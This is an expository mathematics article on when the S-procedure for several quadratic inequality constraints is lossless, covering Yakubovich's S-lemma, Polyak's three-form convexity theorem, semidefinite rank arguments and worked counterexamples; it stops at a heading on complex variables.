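# When the S-procedure with several quadratic constraints is lossless

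## What does it mean for several quadratic constraints to be combined without loss?

The S-procedure is a method for proving that one quadratic inequality follows from others. It multiplies each given inequality by a nonnegative number, adds the results, and checks whether the sum implies the desired inequality. Control engineers began using it in the 1940s to show that certain nonlinear systems are stable, and it is now a standard tool of optimisation. A proof of this kind is always correct, but there may be no such proof even when the inequality does follow. Much of the theory is about the conditions that guarantee a proof exists whenever the inequality follows.

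A quadratic function of a vector x of n real numbers has the form f(x) = xᵀAx + bᵀx + c, where A is a symmetric matrix, b is a vector and c is a number. If b and c are zero, f is called a quadratic form. The matrix A is positive semidefinite if xᵀAx is never negative, and positive definite if xᵀAx is positive for every nonzero x. A computer can easily check both properties from the eigenvalues of A, which are all nonnegative if A is positive semidefinite and all positive if it is positive definite.

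Quadratic constraints often describe something an engineer knows only roughly. *A Survey of the S-Lemma* (Pólik and Terlaky, 2007) gives the example of a component in a control loop whose output w lies somewhere between αv and βv when its input is v. If α < β, this condition is equivalent to the quadratic inequality (βv − w)(w − αv) ≥ 0. To prove the loop stable, we must show that another quadratic inequality holds for every v and w that satisfy this one.

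In general form, there are quadratic functions f and g₁, ..., gₘ, and the question is whether f(x) ≥ 0 at every x where all the gᵢ(x) ≤ 0. Nobody expects an efficient method that always answers this, since the problem includes integer programming as a special case. The S-procedure puts an easier question in its place: are there numbers y₁, ..., yₘ ≥ 0, called multipliers, such that

f(x) + y₁g₁(x) + ... + yₘgₘ(x) ≥ 0 for every x?

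The constraints on x are gone, leaving a search for multipliers yᵢ that make a certain matrix positive semidefinite. This is a convex problem that solvers handle well. If such multipliers exist, the original implication follows in one line, since f(x) ≥ −Σ yᵢgᵢ(x) ≥ 0 wherever all gᵢ(x) ≤ 0.

The converse, that multipliers exist whenever the implication is true, is the hard part. Derinkuyu and Pınar (2006), in *On the S-procedure and some variants*, call the S-procedure lossless when the converse also holds, so that the two statements are equivalent. The Farkas lemma guarantees this for linear inequalities that have a common solution. For quadratic inequalities, the converse can fail even in very simple cases. Pólik and Terlaky give an example with two variables. If u² ≥ 1, v² ≥ 1, u ≥ 0 and v ≥ 0, then uv ≥ 1, but no multipliers prove it. The quadratic part of the weighted sum would be uv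 − y₁u² − y₂v². For this to be nonnegative everywhere, y₁ and y₂ must both be zero, but that leaves uv, which can be negative.

### The theorem for one constraint

The S-procedure is lossless for a single quadratic constraint that some point satisfies strictly. Vladimir Yakubovich, a Soviet control theorist, proved this in 1971, and the result is now called the S-lemma. Let f and g be any quadratic functions, convex or not, and suppose that some point x̄ satisfies g(x̄) < 0. Then f(x) ≥ 0 wherever g(x) ≤ 0 if and only if there is a multiplier y ≥ 0 with f(x) + yg(x) ≥ 0 for every x.

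The point x̄ is a Slater point, meaning that it satisfies every inequality constraint strictly. Without such a point, the implication can hold even though no multiplier proves it. For example, let x be a real variable, with g(x) = x² and f(x) = x. The constraint x² ≤ 0 leaves only x = 0, where f is zero, so the implication holds. But x + yx² is unbounded below for y = 0, and for y > 0 it has minimum −1/(4y), at x = −1/(2y). This minimum approaches zero as y grows but is negative for every finite y.

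For one constraint the condition is easy to test. Lecture notes from Princeton University show that, in the sign convention used here, a Slater point exists exactly when the symmetric matrix with blocks A, b/2, bᵀ/2 and c, built from the coefficients of g, has a negative eigenvalue. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden convexity of quadratic systems and its application to quadratic programming*, go further and state that a single constraint is lossless for every f only if it has a Slater point. That needs two provisos which their theorem omits: some x must satisfy the constraint, and g must not be identically zero. (If g is zero everywhere, the implication already amounts to f ≥ 0 everywhere, and no Slater point is needed.)

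Finsler (1937) proved a version of the theorem for an equality constraint, now called Finsler's lemma, in *Über das Vorkommen definiter und semidefiniter Formen in Scharen quadratischer Formen*. Lloyd Dines gave a new proof in *On the mapping of quadratic forms* (1941) and also found a fact about the convexity of pairs of forms that turned out to matter more. Lur'e and Postnikov used the S-procedure on control problems in 1944 with no theory to justify it. Yakubovich justified it using Dines's fact, some thirty years after Dines published it. The S stands for stability and was the name of an auxiliary matrix in early stability calculations. Gusev and Likhtarnikov (2006) tell the history at length in *Kalman-Popov-Yakubovich lemma and the S-procedure*.

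### From functions to forms

Most of the theory deals with forms, because scaling x by t only multiplies a form's value by t². One extra variable τ turns any quadratic function into a form:

f̃(x, τ) = xᵀAx + τbᵀx + τ²c.

Setting τ = 1 gives back f. For any other nonzero τ, f̃(x, τ) = τ²f(x/τ), so f̃ has the same sign at (x, τ) as f has at x/τ. The points with τ = 0 are new and correspond to directions in which x goes to infinity. This step, called homogenisation, does not change which multipliers work because, by continuity, a quadratic function is nonnegative everywhere exactly when its homogenised form is.

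Homogenizing can, however, change whether the implication is true, because the implication must now hold at τ = 0 as well. With one constraint and a Slater point, it holds there whenever the original implication is true. Pólik and Terlaky prove this by first shifting the coordinates so that the Slater point is the origin and g(0) < 0. If the implication failed at τ = 0, some x would make the quadratic part of f negative and that of g at most zero. Then f(λx) would be negative for all large λ of either sign, because the quadratic part dominates. In g(λx), the quadratic term is at most zero and the constant term is negative, and we can choose the sign of λ so that the linear term is at most zero too. Both f(λx) and g(λx) would then be negative, so the original implication would be false.

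Two constraints can require opposite signs of λ. Take g₁(x) = x − 1 and g₂(x) = −x − 1, which together confine x to the interval from −1 to 1, and f(x) = 1 − x², which is nonnegative there. The origin is a Slater point. At τ = 0 both homogenised constraints vanish and allow every x, while f̃ = −x², so the implication fails. No multipliers exist either, because linear constraints cannot cancel the term −x². This particular problem does not arise if one of the constraints keeps x inside a ball, because at τ = 0 such a constraint forces x = 0.

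### The convexity test

Two ways of recognising a lossless S-procedure recur throughout the subject, and the older one is geometric. It uses the joint image, which is the set of all vectors (f(x), g₁(x), ..., gₘ(x)) in m + 1 dimensions as x ranges over the whole space. Let K be the region where the first coordinate is negative and the others are at most zero. The implication holds exactly when the joint image contains no point of K, since any x whose vector lies in K is a counterexample.

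K is convex. If the joint image is convex as well, then two convex sets do not meet, and a hyperplane separates them. The coefficients of that hyperplane are numbers α₀, α₁, ..., αₘ, not all zero, such that the weighted sum of coordinates is at most zero on K and at least zero on the joint image. Because K extends without limit in every negative direction, none of the coefficients can be negative. On the joint image this means

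α₀f(x) + α₁g₁(x) + ... + αₘgₘ(x) ≥ 0 for every x.

If α₀ is positive, dividing by it gives the multipliers yᵢ = αᵢ/α₀. The Slater point rules out α₀ = 0. If α₀ were 0, f would drop out and the sum of the αᵢgᵢ would have to be nonnegative everywhere. But at the Slater point every gᵢ is negative and at least one αᵢ is positive, so the sum is negative. In the earlier example with f(x) = x and g(x) = x², the only line that separates the two sets has α₀ = 0.

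Dines showed that the joint image of two quadratic forms is convex, whatever the number of variables. Yakubovich's theorem for forms follows directly, and homogenisation extends it to functions. Dines also remarked, in *On the mapping of n quadratic forms* (1942), that the image of three forms in two variables lies on a conical surface and need not be convex. Hiriart-Urruty and Torki (2002), in *Permanently Going Back and Forth between the "Quadratic World" and the "Convexity World"*, give an easily checked example with the forms x₁² − 2x₁x₂, x₂² − 2x₁x₂ and 2x₁x₂. Where the third form is zero, x₁ or x₂ must be zero, so the joint image contains the points (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) but not their midpoint.

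De Lara and Hiriart-Urruty (2021) stress in *A fresh geometrical look at the general S-procedure* that the hyperplane argument works even if the joint image is not convex, as long as an enlarged version of it is. One such version is the set obtained by adding every vector with nonnegative coordinates to each point. Raising coordinates cannot move a point into K, so this enlarged set avoids K whenever the joint image does. If all the functions are convex, the enlarged set is convex, though the joint image often is not. De Lara and Hiriart-Urruty also prove that, given a Slater point, multipliers exist if and only if the convex hull of the joint image, the smallest convex set that contains it, avoids K. Convexity of the joint image is thus sufficient but not necessary, since a nonconvex image causes no loss for a particular f if its convex hull avoids K.

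We can also picture the enlarged set by loosening the constraints. Let φ(w) be the least value of f(x) subject to gᵢ(x) ≤ wᵢ for every i. Apart from boundary points, the enlarged set is the region on and above the graph of φ. Multipliers define a plane through the origin that never rises above this graph, because f + Σ yᵢgᵢ ≥ 0 everywhere exactly when φ(w) ≥ −Σ yᵢwᵢ for every w. If φ is convex, the implication holds, and there is a Slater point, then such a plane exists. For f(x) = x and g(x) = x², we get φ(w) = −√w. Its graph is vertical at the origin, which is why no finite slope was steep enough.

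Nguyen and colleagues discuss an example in which convexity fails with only one variable and two constraints. Let f(x) = x − x², with the constraints x² ≤ 1 and x ≥ 0. The function f is nonnegative on the feasible interval from 0 to 1, and x = 1/2 is a Slater point. Valid multipliers would have to make x − x² + y₁(x² − 1) − y₂x nonnegative for every x. This requires y₁ ≥ 1, since otherwise the coefficient of x² is negative, but the sum equals −y₁ at x = 0, so no valid multipliers exist. The points x = 0 and x = 1 give the value vectors (0, −1, 0) and (0, 0, −1). The enlarged set contains both vectors but not their midpoint (0, −1/2, −1/2), so it is not convex. Containing the midpoint would require f(x) ≤ 0 for some x between 1/2 and about 0.707, but f is at least 0.2 on that interval.

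If the second constraint is x ≤ 0 instead of x ≥ 0, the enlarged set is convex. The least value of f on the interval from −1 to 0 is then −2, and the multiplier 3/2 on x² − 1 ≤ 0 proves it, since x − x² + 2 + (3/2)(x² − 1) = (x + 1)²/2. Nguyen and colleagues explain the difference by a sliding argument. In favourable cases, a solution can be moved in some direction to the boundary of the ball x² ≤ 1 without violating the other constraints or raising a suitable convex combination of f and the ball constraint. With x ≥ 0, no such direction exists. De Lara and Hiriart-Urruty had conjectured that the enlarged set can fail to be convex for three or more quadratic functions, but had no example. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the case with x ≥ 0 confirms the conjecture.

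Researchers are still looking for weaker forms of convexity. In *Conditional Infimum, Hidden Convexity and S-Procedure*, Chancelier and De Lara (2026) treat least values such as φ(w) as an analogue of conditional probability and derive new sufficient conditions from them. *Sharp Quadratic Majorants of Weighted Power Means of Quadratic Forms* (2026) relies on a related weaker condition, which requires only that the least attainable value of one form be a convex function of the prescribed values of the others.

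### The rank-one test

The other approach is algebraic and closer to what a solver computes. Suppose f and the gᵢ are quadratic forms with matrices A and Bᵢ, and let M•X be the sum of the products of corresponding entries of M and X. Then xᵀAx = A•(xxᵀ), which is linear in xxᵀ. A counterexample to the implication is therefore a matrix X = xxᵀ with A•X < 0 and every Bᵢ•X ≤ 0. Matrices of the form xxᵀ are exactly the positive semidefinite matrices of rank at most one. The semidefinite relaxation drops the rank condition and allows any positive semidefinite X that satisfies the same inequalities.

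If multipliers yᵢ make M = A + Σ yᵢBᵢ positive semidefinite, then the relaxation has no solution. Any positive semidefinite X is a sum of matrices ppᵀ, so M•X is a sum of terms pᵀMp and cannot be negative. But a solution X of the relaxation would make M•X negative.

Conversely, suppose the relaxation has no solution. As X runs over the positive semidefinite matrices, the vectors (A•X, B₁•X, ..., Bₘ•X) form a convex set, because the matrices do and the expressions are linear. This set avoids K, so a hyperplane gives multipliers as before, and the Slater point again excludes a zero weight on f. So, given a Slater point, multipliers exist exactly when the relaxation has no solution. A loss can occur only when the relaxation has a solution X but no vector x makes xxᵀ a solution. If X can always be replaced by some xxᵀ that still satisfies the inequalities, the S-procedure is lossless.

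For one constraint there is a recipe for the replacement, which Pólik and Terlaky set out in detail. Write X as a sum of matrices pₖpₖᵀ. Since B•X ≤ 0, the numbers pₖᵀBpₖ add up to at most zero, though some may be positive. If one is positive and another negative, say for p and q, replace the pair by

(p + αq)/√(1 + α²) and (q − αp)/√(1 + α²).

This rotation leaves ppᵀ + qqᵀ unchanged for every α, and because B has opposite signs at p and q, some α makes the value of B at the first new vector zero. We set that vector aside and repeat with the rest, whose B values still add up to at most zero, until every vector satisfies the constraint. The values of A at these vectors add up to A•X, which is negative, so at least one of them is negative, and that vector is the required x. (For functions that are not forms, x has an extra coordinate τ, which may be zero; a small step toward the Slater point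 then makes it nonzero.) This method fails with a second constraint, because the α that makes the value of B₁ zero usually doesn't do the same for B₂. Polyak's 1998 theorem overcomes this problem for two constraints if there are at least three variables and a positive definite combination of the matrices.

For forms, the rank-one test and the convexity test measure the same gap. The vectors (A•X, B₁•X, ..., Bₘ•X) are sums of points of the joint image, and together they form its convex hull. If there is a solution X but none of the form xxᵀ, then the convex hull meets K and the joint image does not.

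### A failure with three constraints

Pólik and Terlaky take a three-variable example from Ben-Tal and Nemirovski that is small enough to check by hand. The matrix A has 1 on the diagonal and 1.1 everywhere else. The three constraint matrices are diagonal. B₁ has the entries −2.1, 1, 1, while B₂ and B₃ have the −2.1 in the second and third positions, respectively. Each constraint has the value −0.1 at (1, 1, 1), so that vector is a Slater point.

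Pólik and Terlaky argue for the implication from a plot, but a short calculation proves it. The constraint for B₁ reads x₂² + x₃² ≤ 2.1x₁², or, after adding x₁² to both sides, x₁² + x₂² + x₃² ≤ 3.1x₁². The other two are the same with x₂ and x₃ on the right. No nonzero x that satisfies them can have a zero coordinate. As everything is a form, we may scale x so that the sum of squares is 3.1. Each square is then at least 1, and since the three add up to 3.1, none exceeds 1.1. Now

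xᵀAx = 1.1(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)² − 0.1(x₁² + x₂² + x₃²) = 1.1(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)² − 0.31.

The sum x₁ + x₂ + x₃ is closest to zero when one coordinate has the opposite sign to the other two, and its absolute value is then at least 1 + 1 − √1.1, about 0.951. Hence xᵀAx is at least 0.68, so the implication holds with a margin.

Now let X be the matrix with 2 on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are 0, 3 and 3, so it is positive semidefinite. The diagonal contributes 6 to A•X and the six other entries contribute −6.6, which makes A•X = −0.6. For each constraint, Bᵢ•X = 2(−2.1 + 1 + 1) = −0.2. For any multipliers y₁, y₂, y₃ ≥ 0 it follows that

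(A + y₁B₁ + y₂B₂ + y₃B₃)•X = −0.6 − 0.2(y₁ + y₂ + y₃) < 0,

and so the matrix in brackets is never positive semidefinite. No multipliers exist.

X is the sum of ppᵀ over the three vectors (1, −1, 0), (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1). A has the value −0.2 at each of them, so any one of them would refute the implication if it satisfied all the constraints, but each violates one. The vector (1, −1, 0) gives B₁ and B₂ the value −1.1 but B₃ the value 2, and the other two vectors each violate a different constraint by the same amount. For each constraint, the values at the three vectors add up to 2 − 1.1 − 1.1 = −0.2, so X satisfies the relaxed constraints and the S-procedure fails.

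Pólik and Terlaky call a general extension to three or more constraints "practically hopeless". A much weaker theorem about quadratic forms holds without extra assumptions. If the implication holds and the number of constraints m is at most the number of variables n, some choice of nonnegative multipliers gives A + Σ yᵢBᵢ at least n − m + 1 nonnegative eigenvalues. For m = 1, all n eigenvalues are nonnegative, which is the S-lemma. Each further constraint lowers the guaranteed number by one. In the example, the theorem guarantees one nonnegative eigenvalue out of three, and A already has one with every multiplier set to zero, since its eigenvalues are 3.2, −0.1 and −0.1.

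## When do two constraints lose nothing?

The S-procedure is lossless for two constraints if f, g₁ and g₂ are quadratic forms in at least three variables, some point satisfies both constraints strictly, and some weighted sum of the three matrices is positive definite. This follows from a convexity theorem that Boris Polyak, a Russian control theorist, published in *Convexity of quadratic transformations and its use in control and optimization* (1998). Let A, B₁ and B₂ be symmetric n × n matrices with n ≥ 3. If there are numbers μ₀, μ₁ and μ₂ for which

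μ₀A + μ₁B₁ + μ₂B₂

is positive definite, then the joint image of the three forms is convex. It is also a closed cone that contains no full line through the origin. Hiriart-Urruty and Torki state the result as an equivalence: a positive definite combination exists exactly when the joint image has all these properties and the three forms vanish together only at x = 0. *Aggregations of quadratic inequalities and hidden hyperplane convexity* (2022) credits the convexity theorem to the geometer Eugenio Calabi.

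If the joint image is convex and a Slater point exists, the hyperplane argument from the previous section gives multipliers for every true implication.

The weights μ may have any sign, so the existence of a positive definite combination does not determine whether the implication is true. For f(x) = −|x|², a weight of −1 on A alone gives a positive definite combination, although f is negative everywhere except at the origin.

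### The proof from the unit sphere

Dines showed that two quadratic forms always have a convex joint image over the whole space. Brickman (1961), in *On the field of values of a matrix*, later proved that with three or more variables the image of the unit sphere alone is convex. This can fail with two variables. For example, the forms x₁² − x₂² and 2x₁x₂ together map the unit circle onto itself, so the image contains no points inside the circle.

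Contino, Fongi and Muro (2021), in *Polyak's theorem on Hilbert spaces*, derive Polyak's theorem from Brickman's. They relabel the forms if necessary so that μ₂ is not zero, then replace g₂ with the positive definite form h = μ₀f + μ₁g₁ + μ₂g₂. This replacement is an invertible linear map of the value vectors, so the joint image is convex before the replacement exactly when it is convex after it. A linear change of variables then turns h into |x|². On the unit sphere the value vectors become (f(x), g₁(x), 1), and by Brickman's theorem they form a convex set. Scaling x by t multiplies its value vector by t², so the full joint image is the cone over that convex set and is therefore convex. The same argument works in infinitely many dimensions, though they show that the image need not be closed there.

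Brickman's theorem has an elementary proof, which Pólik and Terlaky reproduce. Let p and q be the two forms, and let c be a point on the segment between (p(x), q(x)) and (p(y), q(y)), where x and y are unit vectors. We can assume that c = (0, 0), p(x) = p(y) = 0 and q(x) > 0 > q(y), because adding multiples of the squared norm to the forms only shifts their values on the unit sphere, and we can replace the forms by linear combinations of each other. It is then enough to find a nonzero z with p(z) = q(z) = 0, since z can be rescaled to length one.

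In a three-dimensional subspace that contains x and y, the zero set of p is a cone, a plane, a pair of planes or the whole subspace. In each case, a path within the zero set joins x to y or −y without passing through the origin. Since q(−y) = q(y), q changes sign along this path, so it is zero somewhere on it. In two dimensions, the zero set of p can be two lines through the origin. If x lies on one line and y on the other, every path within the zero set from x to y or −y passes through the origin.

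### The proof by counting ranks

The rank-one test leads to the same theorem. The task is to replace a positive semidefinite matrix X with some xxᵀ without changing the values of A•X, B₁•X and B₂•X. Alexander Barvinok (1995) and Gábor Pataki (1998) found how far the rank can be reduced by comparing the number of unknowns with the number of equations. If X has rank r, we can write X = VVᵀ, where V has r columns, and consider the matrices V(I + tH)Vᵀ for a symmetric r × r matrix H. H has r(r + 1)/2 free entries, and keeping m values fixed imposes m linear equations on them. If r(r + 1)/2 > m, some nonzero H satisfies them all. We then move t away from zero until I + tH becomes singular, and the rank drops. Repeating this gives a matrix with the same m values whose rank r satisfies r(r + 1)/2 ≤ m.

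For f and one constraint, m = 2, and the bound r(r + 1)/2 ≤ m on the rank r allows only rank one, which gives the S-lemma again. With a second constraint, m = 3, and the bound also allows rank two, since 2 · 3/2 = 3.

With the positive definite combination h and a third variable, we can reduce the rank of the remaining matrix from two to one. We write the matrix as X = ppᵀ + qqᵀ, scaled so that h(p) + h(q) = 1, and subtract multiples of h from f and g₁ so that the values of each new form at p and q add up to zero. The rotation from the one-constraint recipe makes the new f vanish at both vectors. The new g₁ then has opposite values at p and q, and the walk in Brickman's proof, which needs the third variable, leads to a nonzero vector z where both new forms vanish. Because h is positive definite, we can scale z so that h(z) = 1, and zzᵀ then has the same three values as X. Hiriart-Urruty and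 Torki report a bound by Poon (1997) for forms on the unit sphere, under which two forms need only rank one, except when n = 2, where they need rank two.

### Two variables are not enough

Pólik and Terlaky give a two-variable example, again from Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, with λ = 1.1, μ = 0.818 and ν = 1.344:

f(x) = (λx₁ + x₂)(μx₁ − x₂),

g₁(x) = (νx₁ + x₂)(x₂ − μx₁),

g₂(x) = (x₂ + λx₁)(x₂ − λx₁).

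The vector (1, 0) is a Slater point, and −1.15A − 0.005B₁ − B₂ is barely positive definite, with a determinant of about 0.0003. If x₁ = 0, then g₁ = x₂², so every nonzero feasible x has x₁ ≠ 0. We can therefore scale x so that x₁ = 1 and write s for x₂. Then g₁ ≤ 0 means −1.344 ≤ s ≤ 0.818, and g₂ ≤ 0 means −1.1 ≤ s ≤ 1.1. Both hold when −1.1 ≤ s ≤ 0.818, which is exactly where f = (1.1 + s)(0.818 − s) is nonnegative, so the implication is true.

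Nevertheless, no nonnegative multipliers y₁ and y₂ make A + y₁B₁ + y₂B₂ positive semidefinite. The traces of A, B₁ and B₂ are about −0.100, about −0.099 and exactly −0.21, so every such sum has a negative trace, which a positive semidefinite matrix cannot have.

Two variables are enough if a linear combination of B₁ and B₂ alone is positive definite. A change of variables then makes both constraint matrices diagonal, so the constraints depend only on u = x₁² and v = x₂². In the new variables, f has the form ax₁² + 2bx₁x₂ + cx₂². For given u and v, we can choose the signs of x₁ and x₂ to minimize the middle term, so the least value of f is au + cv − 2|b|√(uv). This is convex in u and v, so multipliers exist. In the example no such combination exists, because there is a positive definite matrix X with B₁•X = B₂•X = 0.

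### Common zeros

The same example also shows that the hypothesis of a positive definite combination is necessary. If we add a third variable x₃ that appears in none of the forms, the implication still holds, there is still a Slater point, and there are still no multipliers. But all three forms vanish at (0, 0, 1), so every weighted sum of them also vanishes there and cannot be positive definite.

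A common zero of the three forms other than the origin rules out a positive definite combination in this way. Finsler proved the converse for two forms in at least three variables. If they vanish together only at the origin, some combination is positive definite. The converse fails for three forms. The forms x₁² − x₂², 2x₁x₂ and x₃² − x₁² vanish together only at the origin, but their matrices all have trace zero, so every combination does too and none is positive definite. Their joint image is not convex either. It contains (0, 2, −1) and (0, −2, −1), from the vectors (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0), but not the midpoint (0, 0, −1), which would require x₁ = x₂ = 0 and x₃² = −1. Pólik and Terlaky give an exact criterion for any number of matrices. A positive definite combination exists exactly when no nonzero positive semidefinite S satisfies M•S = 0 for every matrix M in the list. In this example,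 the identity is such an S.

*A note on quadratic forms* proves a weaker result without assuming that some combination of the matrices is positive definite. If three quadratic forms are never all negative at once, then some weighted average of their matrices has at most one negative eigenvalue.

Common zeros also arise in optimisation. Let v be the least value of a quadratic function f₀ subject to g₁ ≤ 0 and g₂ ≤ 0, and suppose both constraints are active at a minimiser x*, meaning g₁(x*) = g₂(x*) = 0. To prove the bound v, we apply the S-procedure to f = f₀ − v. After homogenisation, all three forms vanish at (x*, 1), so Polyak's theorem does not apply to the homogenised problem at the exact bound.

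It may still apply to every bound v′ slightly below v. In that case multipliers exist for each v′, and at a Slater point x̄ they satisfy

y₁|g₁(x̄)| + y₂|g₂(x̄)| ≤ f₀(x̄) − v′.

They therefore stay bounded as v′ approaches v, and a limit of them proves the bound v itself.

### Forms with constants

We can avoid this difficulty if f₀, g₁ and g₂ are quadratic forms plus constants. The constants only shift the joint image of the forms, which stays convex. We therefore need a positive definite combination of only the original n × n matrices, and a common zero at (x*, 1) does not matter. Foucart and Liao (2021), in *Optimal Recovery from Inaccurate Data in Hilbert Spaces*, quote Polyak's version of this result, which assumes a positive definite combination of B₁ and B₂ alone. By the shifting argument, a positive definite combination of all three matrices also suffices.

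Pólik and Terlaky apply the result to sums of ellipsoids. Suppose that two measurement errors u and v lie in ellipsoids uᵀP₁u ≤ 1 and vᵀP₂v ≤ 1, and we want an ellipsoid with matrix P₀ that is certain to contain u + v. The function f is then 1 − (u + v)ᵀP₀(u + v), and the constraints are uᵀP₁u − 1 ≤ 0 and vᵀP₂v − 1 ≤ 0. Adding the two constraint forms gives uᵀP₁u + vᵀP₂v, which is positive definite in the combined vector (u, v). If u and v have at least two coordinates each, there are at least four variables, so Polyak's theorem applies. The ellipsoid contains every sum u + v if and only if there are multipliers y₁, y₂ ≥ 0 with y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1 and

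y₁uᵀP₁u + y₂vᵀP₂v − (u + v)ᵀP₀(u + v) ≥ 0 for all u and v.

A solver can search for P₀ and the multipliers together, for instance to minimize the largest eigenvalue of P₀.

Hoang and Nguyen (2026), in *Hidden Convexity of the Joint Range of Three Quadratic Forms and Applications*, remove the restriction on the dimension. For three forms, they prove that the enlarged set from the previous section, in which coordinates may be raised, is convex exactly when either some combination of the forms with nonnegative weights, not all zero, is positive semidefinite, or some vector makes all three forms negative. In the second case, scaling that vector up makes f fall below any bound while the constraints still hold, so the constraints imply no lower bound on f. In the first case, two constraints with a Slater point are lossless for forms plus constants, whatever the number of variables. The first case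 holds, for example, whenever one of the three forms is convex.

Their proof also starts with the rank count, which gives rank two. But the enlarged set allows the values to decrease, so Hoang and Nguyen can hold two of them fixed and lower the third until the rank drops to one. The nonnegative combination guarantees that at least one of the three values can be lowered this way.

For pure forms without constants, their S-lemma gives nothing new. With a Slater point, a positive semidefinite combination with nonnegative weights must have a positive weight on A, and dividing by that weight already gives the multipliers. With constants, the theorem is useful and covers every true implication that Polyak's theorem covers. If Polyak's hypotheses hold, the enlarged set is convex. A true implication rules out the second condition, so the first must hold.

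Intervals are a case with only two variables that we can check by hand. If |u| ≤ 1 and |v| ≤ 2, then |u + v| ≤ 3, and the multipliers 1/3 and 2/3 prove it:

1 − (u + v)²/9 + (1/3)(u² − 1) + (2/3)(v²/4 − 1) = (2u − v)²/18.

### Why linear terms cause losses

With linear terms, we must homogenise first and then track τ² along with f and the two constraints, which makes four forms.

With one constraint there are three forms, and Polyak's theorem still applies. Let f and g be quadratic functions in at least two variables, with linear terms allowed, and suppose that some combination of their matrices is positive definite. Adding a large multiple of τ² gives a positive definite combination of the homogenised forms and τ², in at least three variables. The joint image of these three forms is therefore convex, and so is its slice at τ² = 1, which is the set of all pairs (f(x), g(x)). Polyak proved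 this in the same 1998 paper. The assumption of a positive definite combination cannot be dropped here either. De Lara and Hiriart-Urruty give the example of 2x₁² − x₂² and x₁ + x₂, whose joint image consists of all points (a, b) with a ≥ −2b² and is not convex.

The Celis-Dennis-Tapia problem, a standard example with two constraints and linear terms, is to minimise a quadratic function over the intersection of two ellipsoids with different centres. It comes from optimisation methods that keep each step short while limiting how far it violates linearised constraints. Both constraint matrices are positive definite, so they satisfy Polyak's condition, but the lower bound from multipliers can still fall below the true minimum.

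Hoang and Nguyen have a one-variable example of the nonconvexity that causes this, with the functions −2t² + 3t, t² − t and t² − 3t. We can turn it into a small problem of this kind by minimising f(t) = −2t² + 3t subject to t² − t ≤ 1 and t² − 3t ≤ 1. In one variable the two ellipsoids are intervals, and they overlap from about −0.303 to 1.618. Since f is concave, its minimum lies at an endpoint, and it is about −1.09, at the left one. The best bound from multipliers is −2. With y₁ = 3/2 and y₂ = 1/2,

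f(t) + (3/2)(t² − t − 1) + (1/2)(t² − 3t − 1) = −2 for every t.

No other choice of y₁ and y₂ does better, because their sum must be at least 2 to cancel −2t², and the weighted sum at t = 0 is −(y₁ + y₂), which is then at most −2. The relaxation reaches −2 by averaging the points t = −1 and t = 1. The first violates both constraints, the second satisfies both strictly, and on average both hold with equality. The loss comes from how the constraints describe the feasible set, since a single quadratic constraint with roots at the two endpoints describes the same interval and, by the S-lemma, would give the exact minimum.

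Amir Beck and Yonina Eldar published a condition in 2006 that rules out such a gap. It applies when the problem has a Slater point and some combination of B₁ and B₂ is positive definite, which is always true for ellipsoids. With y₁ and y₂ set to the multipliers that give the best bound, the bound is exact if M = A + y₁B₁ + y₂B₂ has any number of zero eigenvalues other than one.

The companion theorem for two functions explains why. The bound is the minimum of L = f + y₁g₁ + y₂g₂, and it is exact if some minimiser of L satisfies both constraints, with equality wherever the multiplier is positive. The relaxation only guarantees that minimisers of L satisfy these requirements on average. If M has no zero eigenvalue, L has a single minimiser, which must therefore satisfy them. With two or more zero eigenvalues, the minimisers fill a plane or a larger flat space. The pairs (g₁, g₂) on that space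 form a closed convex set, so a single minimiser attains the average. With exactly one zero eigenvalue, the minimisers form a line, and the pairs (g₁, g₂) can form a curve that does not contain the average. This happens in the one-variable example, where M = −2 + 3/2 + 1/2 = 0. Foucart and Liao note that two constraints with linear terms are lossless over complex variables.

### Four forms and beyond

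Polyak's theorem does not extend to four forms. The three-variable counterexample in the previous section satisfies all the theorem's other hypotheses, since −(B₁ + B₂ + B₃) is 0.1 times the identity matrix. Adding variables does not help. If we add x₄² to f and leave the constraints unchanged, the implication remains true but there are still no multipliers, even though A plus a large multiple of −(B₁ + B₂ + B₃) is positive definite.

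To see the reason, take any three forms and add |x|² as a fourth, which supplies a positive definite combination at once. If that were enough for convexity, the slice of the joint image at |x|² = 1 would also be convex, and Brickman's theorem would hold for any three forms. Polyak and Scherbakov (2015), in *Quadratic Transformations*, give three forms for which it does not:

x₂² + 2x₁x₃, x₁² + x₂² + 2x₃² and 2x₁² + x₂² + x₃².

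At the unit vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the three forms take the values (0, 1, 2) and (0, 2, 1). No unit vector gives their midpoint, (0, 1.5, 1.5). On the unit sphere the last two forms sum to 3 − x₂², so a unit vector with the midpoint's values would need x₂ = 0 and x₁² = x₃² = 1/2. The first form would then be 1 or −1, not 0.

However, the limit of three applies to the number of linearly independent matrices, not the number of inequalities. *Polyak's convexity theorem, Yuan's lemma and S-lemma* (Song and Xia, 2021) allows any number of forms whose matrices are all linear combinations of the same three, provided that some combination of those three is positive definite and n ≥ 3. The joint image of all the forms is then a linear image of the convex set in Polyak's theorem, so it is also convex. This covers problems with two-sided constraints such as α₁ ≤ xᵀB₁x ≤ β₁ and α₂ ≤ xᵀB₂x ≤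 β₂. These are four inequalities, but together with f they involve only three matrices.

Polyak's theorem also helps describe sets defined by three quadratic inequalities. Adding the inequalities with nonnegative weights gives new inequalities that every point of the set satisfies. For example, if a set in the plane is defined by x² + y² < 9 and −xy < −1, adding twice the second inequality to the first gives (x − y)² < 7. Together with x² + y² < 9, this describes the convex hull of the set exactly. Yildiran showed in 2009 that two such sums suffice to describe the convex hull of a set defined by two strict quadratic inequalities, unless the hull is the whole space.

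Dey, Muñoz and Serrano (2021), in *On obtaining the convex hull of quadratic inequalities via aggregations*, extend this to three strict inequalities in at least three variables, if the homogenised matrices have a positive definite combination and the hull is not the whole space. Any point outside the hull lies on a hyperplane that misses the set. On this hyperplane, the three homogenised forms are never all negative. Polyak's theorem, applied there, gives a nonnegative combination of the forms that is never negative on the hyperplane, so the corresponding summed inequality excludes the point. Dey and colleagues conjecture that the description may need infinitely many such sums. They also show that sums can fail to give the hull if there are more than three inequalities or no positive definite combination.

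## Why do complex variables allow more constraints?

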